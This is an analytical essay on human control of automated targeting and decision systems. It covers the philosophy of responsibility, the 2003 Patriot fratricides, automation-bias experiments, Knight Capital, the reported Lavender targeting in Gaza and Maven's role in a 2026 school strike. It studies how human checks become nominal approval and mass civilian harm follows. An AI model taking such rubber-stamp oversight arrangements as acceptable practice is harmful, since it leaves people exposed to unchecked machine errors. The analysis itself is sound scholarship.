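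Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when only tanks are likely to be moving. The commander can also require several kinds of sensor to agree before the weapon fires. Each restriction narrows what the weapon might do and brings it closer to what the commander intends. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood holds that people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the machine applies them.

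Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement for control. If a thermostat keeps an office at 72°F and a colleague with a medical condition needs a warmer room, the owner has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood says the thermostat is still under the owner's control and the owner has merely been forgetful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracking applies to the thermostat and its owner together, and that together they failed to respond to the colleague's needs.

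The disagreement is partly about what people should control. Wood's test is whether the tool does what its user set it to do, while the tracking condition requires the result to reflect the reasons that mattered. Wood's test is easier to pass. Wood argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising that control negligently. A doctor who understood the limit pump but set it carelessly would presumably be in control too.

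On this account, the button pump may be worse than the limit pump even though a person approves every dose. Wood's main example of will-offloading is decision-support software. It gives a recommendation before the person has thought about the case, and people often trust it over their own judgment, so someone who formally makes every decision may end up only accepting the software's recommendations. By contrast, someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through what could go wrong beforehand, because they can't intervene later.

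Wood allows that good design and training can make decision support less harmful in this way. But the advantage of deciding in advance also depends on people doing so. A doctor who accepts the manufacturer's default limits for every patient hands over the decision as the nurse does, but earlier. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and excludes systems that keep learning after deployment, whose behaviour might change after the doctor sets the limits.

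### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the button pump gives a patient a fatal overdose, and the log shows that a nurse confirmed the dose. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator who had little control over what an automated system did. The nearest operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame and so protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

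One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots, who had four minutes and twenty seconds before impact. They made a serious mistake by raising the nose when the aircraft had lost lift and needed to point down. But at the most extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each attempt to lower the nose set it off again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, though not on this aircraft, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

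Soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and that the car's automatic braking was disabled.

Elish does not claim that operators are blameless, only that explanations tend to stop with them. Nor does this always happen. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the malfunction, apart from patients' reports of pain. The nurse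 is in a weaker position, because a Confirm button suggests that there was something to check. (A few famous accidents cannot show how common such misplaced blame is.)

Approvers may feel less responsible than others think they are. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one action felt less morally responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but this could not resolve the emergency, and participants did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions.

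The participants with one action also made the best decisions, but until the final round the software had always left the correct action available. The experiment does not show how they would do with software that was sometimes wrong. It does suggest that being able only to confirm or reject may weaken the sense of responsibility that tracing depends on. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices so that users appear to have a decision to make.

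### Whether anyone is responsible

If the nurse could not have prevented the overdose, perhaps nobody is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes this problem for machines that learn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his argument, the less people can control or intervene in what such machines do, the less we can reasonably hold those people responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

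Tracing is meant to prevent such gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* instead argues that some of them are welcome and that allowing them is an advantage of autonomous machines. A possible example is choosing which of two patients gets a drug when there is only enough for one. However, a hospital could easily misuse this argument to excuse a bad pump.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a responsibility gap by distinguishing being answerable from being to blame. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. In an example Kiener takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of their own. The driver deserves no blame but owes the parents an explanation. By this standard, an accident with an AI system leaves many people answerable, including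 engineers, testers, regulators and users, and each remains answerable even though others contributed. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance".

The nurse had a duty to guard against overdoses and pressed the button that released the fatal one. So the nurse owes the family an answer, even if it is only that the screen showed nothing wrong. If the button had been disconnected and the pump had given the dose anyway, the nurse could truthfully deny causing the death.

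People can therefore be responsible in this limited sense without having had control. But Kiener does not show that anyone deserves blame or punishment, so there may still be harms for which no one does. Sterz and colleagues would say that the nurse was not morally responsible at all, having lacked both the power and the knowledge to prevent the overdose. In practice, the family may hear only from the nurse, whose name is in the log, unless the hospital also requires the pump's developers and the managers who bought it to explain themselves.

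## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: too little time to decide

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen. The US Army has used Patriot, an air defence system, since the 1980s. Both times, the crew had the power to hold fire. The investigations show what people can contribute when they have about a minute to question a machine's classification.

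### How a Patriot battery classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for a small crew. Its software tracks each object on the radar and classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on a radar's signal). The classification depends on how the object flies and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. An object that doesn't reply may be an enemy aircraft, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

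Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

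Patriot inherited the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot began to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which come in too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it is on.

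### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British inquiry's findings. At 2.48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun a descent that matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a nearby battery saw a missile symbol coming directly towards them, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

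The crew had about one minute to decide and very little information. Their encrypted IFF equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which nobody had loaded into the battery's equipment. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, but the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

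The inquiry also criticised decisions made long before that minute. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Instructors had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The published summary does not record how much of the minute the crew used.

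An American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a safeguard meant to give people a second look at each target. Hawley reports that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone switched it to ready.

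Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An airborne early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly. The Patriot system was tracking them as unknown and had not matched its tracks to those of the early-warning aircraft, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations. The Patriot then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile headed for the area it was defending.

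The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings on what happened next. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same thing and concluded that it was itself the target. The three reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

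The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and had forgotten or never knew that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired within seconds. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see two missiles and tried to evade them. In interviews reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, his father said they reached him in less than ten seconds.

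The second look therefore failed because the step meant to come before the decision to fire had become the decision. The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley thinks electromagnetic interference created the false track, and that the interceptor, searching with its own seeker for a missile that didn't exist, found the jet. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review that neighbouring batteries had picked up each other's radar signals. CNA and Central Command say instead that the system misclassified the jet. If interference was the cause, the second battery's report may have come from the same fault as the first, in which case the three reports together were only slightly stronger evidence than one.

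An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an example of the habit, described in section 3, of blaming the nearest operator. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### When a check takes longer than the decision window

Suppose a real anti-radiation missile and a misclassified friendly jet produce the same symbol on the screen, approach in the same way and don't answer an IFF query. Any rule the crew adopts for responding to that screen will hold fire equally often in both cases. In the terms of section 1, a proposal to shoot at the jet is harmful and a proposal to shoot at the missile is harmless, so the detection rate *d* equals the false-stop rate *f*. Being more alert cannot change this. The crew must learn, before the decision window closes, some fact that differs between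 the two cases.

The Tornado shootdown serves as a worked example. The 60-second window comes from the British inquiry. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) allows a crew 10 to 60 seconds to verify a target. The inquiry doesn't state how long it would take to query headquarters, so the last row of the table assumes 30 seconds for each of three steps: reaching headquarters through the neighbouring battery, finding the track there and getting the answer back.

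| Seconds after the symbol appears | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The screen shows an anti-radiation missile |
| 10 | The fastest verification ends |
| 60 | The slowest verification ends and the decision window closes |
| 90 | Headquarters answers (assumed) |

On these figures, the answer arrives half a minute too late. It would arrive in time only if each step took less than 20 seconds, which depends on radios and data links. Without that speed, the crew can either accept the classification or follow a rule that somebody wrote earlier. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the classification, and the rules of engagement then allowed them to fire in self-defence.

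Bertuccelli reports a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, while the British inquiry describes a Patriot crew who launched the missile at the Tornado themselves. The operating mode matters less than it seems to, because the crew had almost no basis for a different decision either way.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits the pattern less well. The time between the order and the impact was far too short for any enquiry, but the evidence that the jets were friendly existed before the false alarm. CNA faults the operator for not monitoring the available information earlier and for not examining the track before giving the order. An operator can make up for a short decision time by collecting evidence beforehand, but only if they know which of the many tracks on the screen will matter.

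After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get such approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Had it been in force earlier, the rule would have saved both aircraft but let most missiles through. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

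### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because real missiles were so rare, those two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements. An operator who judged the system by how rarely it misidentified passing aircraft would have trusted its alarms too much.

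The board blamed poor IFF performance, which exercises had already revealed, and weak links between air defence systems. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains why the crews so readily believed the computer. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operator training never included the warnings. The organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often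 gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers.

American rules already required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's long experience, nobody had defined the phrase, and developers thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, though nominally under human control.

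*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that better crews would probably not have helped much, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the computer. Ding traces the shootdowns to the way the Army bought the software. Soldiers first tried it out when development was nearly complete, too late to change the basic design. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different spending priorities. Ding's explanation is more persuasive for the Tornado, since the fully trained crew lacked the codes and the data link. Training might have helped more in the case of the F/A-18, where somebody could have looked at the track.

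Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever cannot be automated. The operator is supposed to watch for failures, though even a motivated person cannot watch a screen attentively for much more than half an hour if little happens on it. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, in harder conditions than usual and with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge noted that if a computer has the job because it can weigh more information faster than a person, a person cannot verify its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. One of the ironies is that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the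 largest investment in training.

People also accept wrong outputs for reasons other than time pressure. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator and 80 students. The students had to keep a marker on target while watching gauges. Half also had a computerised aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

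When the aid failed to announce an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, participants followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges in front of them conclusively contradicted it. These participants were students, who had less at stake than a missile crew, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar errors among professional pilots in another simulator. A longer decision window or a better data link would therefore give crews a chance to catch a mistake, but some would still miss it.

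The problem continued after the Patriot reforms. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to an American carrier in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The ships had been under attack from missiles and drones, and the cruiser had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and someone then called over the radio for the shooting to stop.

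### Stanislav Petrov's grounds for doubt

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Three weeks earlier, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Oko soon reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

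In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He knew Oko was new and did not trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He also had several minutes to decide, compared with one for the Patriot crew. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, although his superiors needed part of that time.

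Petrov already had the first two reasons when his shift began, so they took no time to gather. The British inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching crews to recognise generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq. A crew who knew which anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to have, and how often the computer got that class wrong, might have had a reason to hesitate without having to call anyone.

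Petrov's case supports only limited conclusions. He said he was never sure the alarm was false and put the odds at about even. An officer who dismissed every alarm out of habit would have made the same report that night, so we cannot tell from this one correct decision how Petrov would have handled a real attack.

### The case for letting the machine fire

Holding fire can kill people too. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Let *q* be the probability that a target is a real missile, *L* the number of people it would kill and *A* the number aboard the aircraft if it is a friendly one. If the interceptor always hits, firing costs fewer lives on average when

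$$q > \frac{A}{A+L}$$

With two people in the aircraft and 28 in the barracks, the threshold for firing is a 2/30, or about 7%, chance that the target is a missile. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (82%) were against real missiles. On these numbers, a crew that cannot learn more should fire, and delaying for the sake of appearances makes things worse. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both accept that an attack by many missiles at once would require a high degree of automation, because people could not keep up.

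But the 82% figure combines two classes of target. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only target Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish a rate, but it supports the inquiry's view that the criteria for that class were too broad for Iraq, and *q* may have been far lower than the crew had reason to think.

CNA makes a different argument for automation, that people with full control of the trigger also make terrible mistakes. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. In one incident in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, and the helicopters that then attacked caused 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching the video had reported children, but their report never reached the commander on the ground, even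 though the decision window was more than 200 times as long as in the Tornado shootdown.

CNA concludes that people should exercise more of their control before the moment of firing. American and allied forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties partly by studying normal life in an area and planning around it, so soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. People could control Patriot this way, however fast an engagement is, by narrowing its target criteria, allowing automatic fire only in areas and at times when no friendly flights are due, and setting up the safe return corridors for aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended.

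They also depend on somebody setting them well. People with time to deliberate had chosen in advance the criteria that matched a descending Tornado to a missile, and nobody revised those criteria for the war in which the Army used them.

Automated financial trading also leaves people little time to decide. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began installing new software on its eight order-routing servers but missed one of them. When trading opened on 1 August, incoming orders triggered an obsolete function still on that server. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted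 on them. Once the losses started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there as well. Knight had no automatic control to stop its orders when they exceeded its capital limits.

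## Lavender in Gaza: twenty seconds per target

An Israeli intelligence officer says that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza he spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom software had marked for bombing. The Patriot crews had about a minute because a missile seemed to be approaching, but the officer faced no such emergency. He was one of six officers who spoke anonymously about the software, called Lavender, to the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham (2024) published their accounts that April in *‘Lavender’*. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said, and Fortune (2024) could not verify it.

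### What the officers described

The officers said that in earlier wars, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that someone was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find that person's address and learn when they were home. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* cites sources who told the Guardian that several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. This process was manageable for a few dozen targets.

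On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The officers say the Israeli military then made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank, although it had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

Lavender supplied the names of suspected militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched surveillance records of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics. Abraham cites examples from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, on how to build a similar machine, including changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The sources say Lavender gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored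 above a threshold became a potential target, and four of the six officers said the list reached about 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, the sources say, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. For junior targets, the officers say, the only identity check left was to confirm that the target was male, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. This could mean just listening to the target's voice.

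The figure of 20 seconds comes from one source, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., though later articles often attribute it to the officers in general. B. said he approved dozens of targets a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". More than one source said the check covered only the target's sex.

Between approval and a strike, officers also estimated how many civilians would die, and tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when the person came home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night when the family was there too.

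### The military's account

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. Under its procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. None of them may rely solely on a person's inclusion in the database. The IDF told the Guardian that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" and that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked.

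In both accounts, software combines intelligence about individuals and a person formally approves each target. Elliott, a war crimes researcher who tries to reconcile the accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the IDF is describing how the process is supposed to work and the officers are describing what they did in those weeks. Elliott also points out that the IDF does not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Its statements mostly concern what its directives require, and officers can have permission to skip an examination that a directive requires.

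The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which contradicts the officers' description of the scores. Abraham obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The lecture is better evidence that such software existed than anonymous testimony is, but he was describing its use in 2021, and it may not have been Lavender.

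The accounts also conflict about civilian deaths. Two officers said that in the first weeks the military allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, without weighing the individual case. The IDF says it assesses every strike separately and never by category.

Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott with a warning against treating unnamed sources' accounts as established fact. Cox thought it just as reasonable to suppose that the IDF used the software to reduce civilian harm while obeying the law. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software proposed. Neither side has given the most useful details, such as how long analysts spent on each name, which files they opened and how many names they refused.

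### What later reporting added

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage and based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In their article *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say the film concerns orders and policies rather than deviations from them. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional.

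One of their officers said that in hundreds of cases he knew from sounds such as a crying baby or a television that a family was at home, and cleared the bombing anyway. "You understand that the objective is to destroy," he explained. Unlike B., who approved targets he knew almost nothing about, this officer knew what mattered and had no intention of refusing. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, he had epistemic access but lacked fitting intentions, so a longer review would have made no difference.

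The film is only partly independent of the 2024 investigation, because the same reporter worked on both and had already published some of the testimony. Zlochin (2026) argues in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and questions whether its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Other newspapers have investigated the same period, and on the film's Hebrew website Abraham and Szor list a December 2024 New York Times report headlined "Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians".

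*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents a legal analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The IDF updated its account in October 2026 and still calls it "completely false" that the software selects targets autonomously or that the military uses it unlawfully.

### What a check of sex can catch

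At twenty seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working ten hours a day would finish in just over two days.

The military did not review or strike everyone on the list. B. said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. According to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), the IDF said that it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November 2023, less than half the 37,000 on the list. The officers disagree about dates. One officer, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, most of it was over before the military approved the lists for automatic use, and few strikes depended on the 20-second check. Another source said that the military began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered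 Gaza.

If the sampled error rate of 10% applied to the whole list, 3,700 people on it were not Hamas operatives. The usual margin of error for a sample of 300 is three to four percentage points, so chance alone would not move this figure very far. The threshold is a bigger problem, because lowering it adds people who look less like known militants. B. said that when it was low, the software "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The error rate at the peak may therefore have been well above 10%. Another source said that some civil defence workers had been labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

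For now, the only harm considered is naming the wrong person. Checking the target's sex catches a misidentified woman but not a misidentified man, so the detection rate is the share of misidentified people who are women. Nobody has published that share. The false-stop rate should be close to zero, since the real operatives are men. The table assumes 3,700 errors among 37,000 names and an officer who always judges sex correctly.

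| Share of errors who are women | Errors stopped | Misidentified men approved | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 185 | 3,515 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 740 | 2,960 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

The last row is probably too generous. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Listening to the voice on the line could reveal that the target's wife now had the phone, but not that his brother did. The software also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, and some relatives of militants because their communication patterns were similar. The sources said that nothing in the procedure would catch such a mistake if the person flagged was a man.

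The detection rate is higher than the false-stop rate, so this check carries some information in the sense of section 1. But it does so for only one kind of error, which is not the most common kind.

### Who set the depth of the check

Going by his own figures, B. seems to have had time to do more. Fifty checks of 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. At five minutes each, they would have taken a little over four hours, which fits into a shift, though he presumably had other duties. Unlike a Patriot crew, the officers also had a long wait between entering a name into the tracking software and that person coming home, and someone could have used it to read the intelligence.

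A thorough review of all 37,000 names, at half an hour each, would have taken 100 analysts working ten hours a day more than 18 days. One officer who defended the arrangement told Abraham that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". That may have been true at the pace commanders demanded, but the pace was also a decision. B. said that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets, and that on days when names ran out, officers attacked at a lower threshold.

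The officer who said there was no time also considered verifying junior militants a waste of manpower and was willing to accept the errors. B. defended the arrangement differently, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is serious because a grieving reviewer might well approve a strike on worse evidence than the software required. But grief and pressure could still influence the choice of threshold. An average accuracy of 90% does not justify ignoring a file showing that this particular man is using his brother's old phone.

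Automation bias may have made the officers more comfortable with the lists, but it is not needed to explain what B. described. The students in Skitka's experiment overlooked gauges they were supposed to watch, whereas B. was following a protocol that did not require him to look at the evidence.

Another rule in the same process did stop strikes. B. said that after the first week, the number of civilians officers could kill alongside a junior target fell from 15 to five. This "made it really difficult for us to attack", because they could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. Commanders later raised the limit. The same officers could therefore block strikes when a rule gave them grounds to refuse.

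### A choice of policy or a choice by the machine

Some experts object to describing any of this as machine autonomy. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, who says that what matters is how the military uses the systems, "and those are human decisions". The officers' account supports him. Lavender could not have launched a strike by itself, and the officers describe people deciding to target junior members, bomb them at home, set the threshold and reduce the human check to confirming the target's sex.

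But those decisions did not name anyone. If one of two civilian men in neighbouring houses had bought a second-hand phone that once belonged to a Hamas member, Lavender could have given him a high score and his neighbour a low one. No commander would have chosen between them, and the officer who approved the first man's name would not have learned why it was on the list. Under this policy, the score would have determined which man could be bombed.

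Commanders chose the rule, and the software determined who was listed under it. Commanders could have changed the list by moving the threshold. Developers could also have changed it, without a new order, by removing civil defence workers from the training data.

Lavender had no nominal autonomy, since a person had to approve each target. Its effective autonomy over which men counted as militants was nearly total. It had less autonomy over who died, because that also depended on the limit on civilian deaths and the supply of bombs. Three officers said that the military used only cheap unguided bombs on junior targets and would not strike those who lived in high-rises, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb.

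The objection is most useful for assigning responsibility. If the officers are right about the sample, the people who approved the lists knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, so they cannot treat a wrongly named man's death as an unforeseeable malfunction. Blaming B. alone would make him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Ben Daniel gives the software a larger role, arguing that leaders already wanted destruction on this scale and that AI supplied the means. He cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets rather than 5,000. When the chief of staff said the military had not approved that many, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. However, Elliott cites air force figures of 3,600 targets bombed in the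 first 100 hours, well before the military adopted Lavender's lists automatically. Another system, the Gospel, which marks buildings, may have contributed to that total. Lavender linked thousands of homes to the names of supposed junior militants, work that had previously taken an officer so long.

Wood's argument in section 3, that people can control a weapon by setting its rules in advance, does not cover this case. Wood's commander knows that the anti-tank weapon cannot recognise a bulldozer and keeps it away from building sites. Lavender's users knew that it confused men who had exchanged phones and could have made officers check for that. Instead, they accepted an error rate, which let them predict roughly how many people the software would misidentify but not which ones.

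## The Minab school strike of 2026: approval based on outdated intelligence

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and American target data still listed it as part of the base. Officers in Gaza said they approved names that software had supplied, whereas the information about Minab came from people. It was years old, and several groups of staff shared the job of checking it.

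### From detection to strike order

American commanders ran the campaign with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes how a target passes through the system:

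1. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst reviews the model's label and decides whether it is right.
4. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
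5. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

A person therefore has to act at least three times: to validate the label, to select the target and to order the strike. Maven also includes a large language model that can summarise documents and suggest courses of action. Until 2026, this model was Anthropic's Claude.

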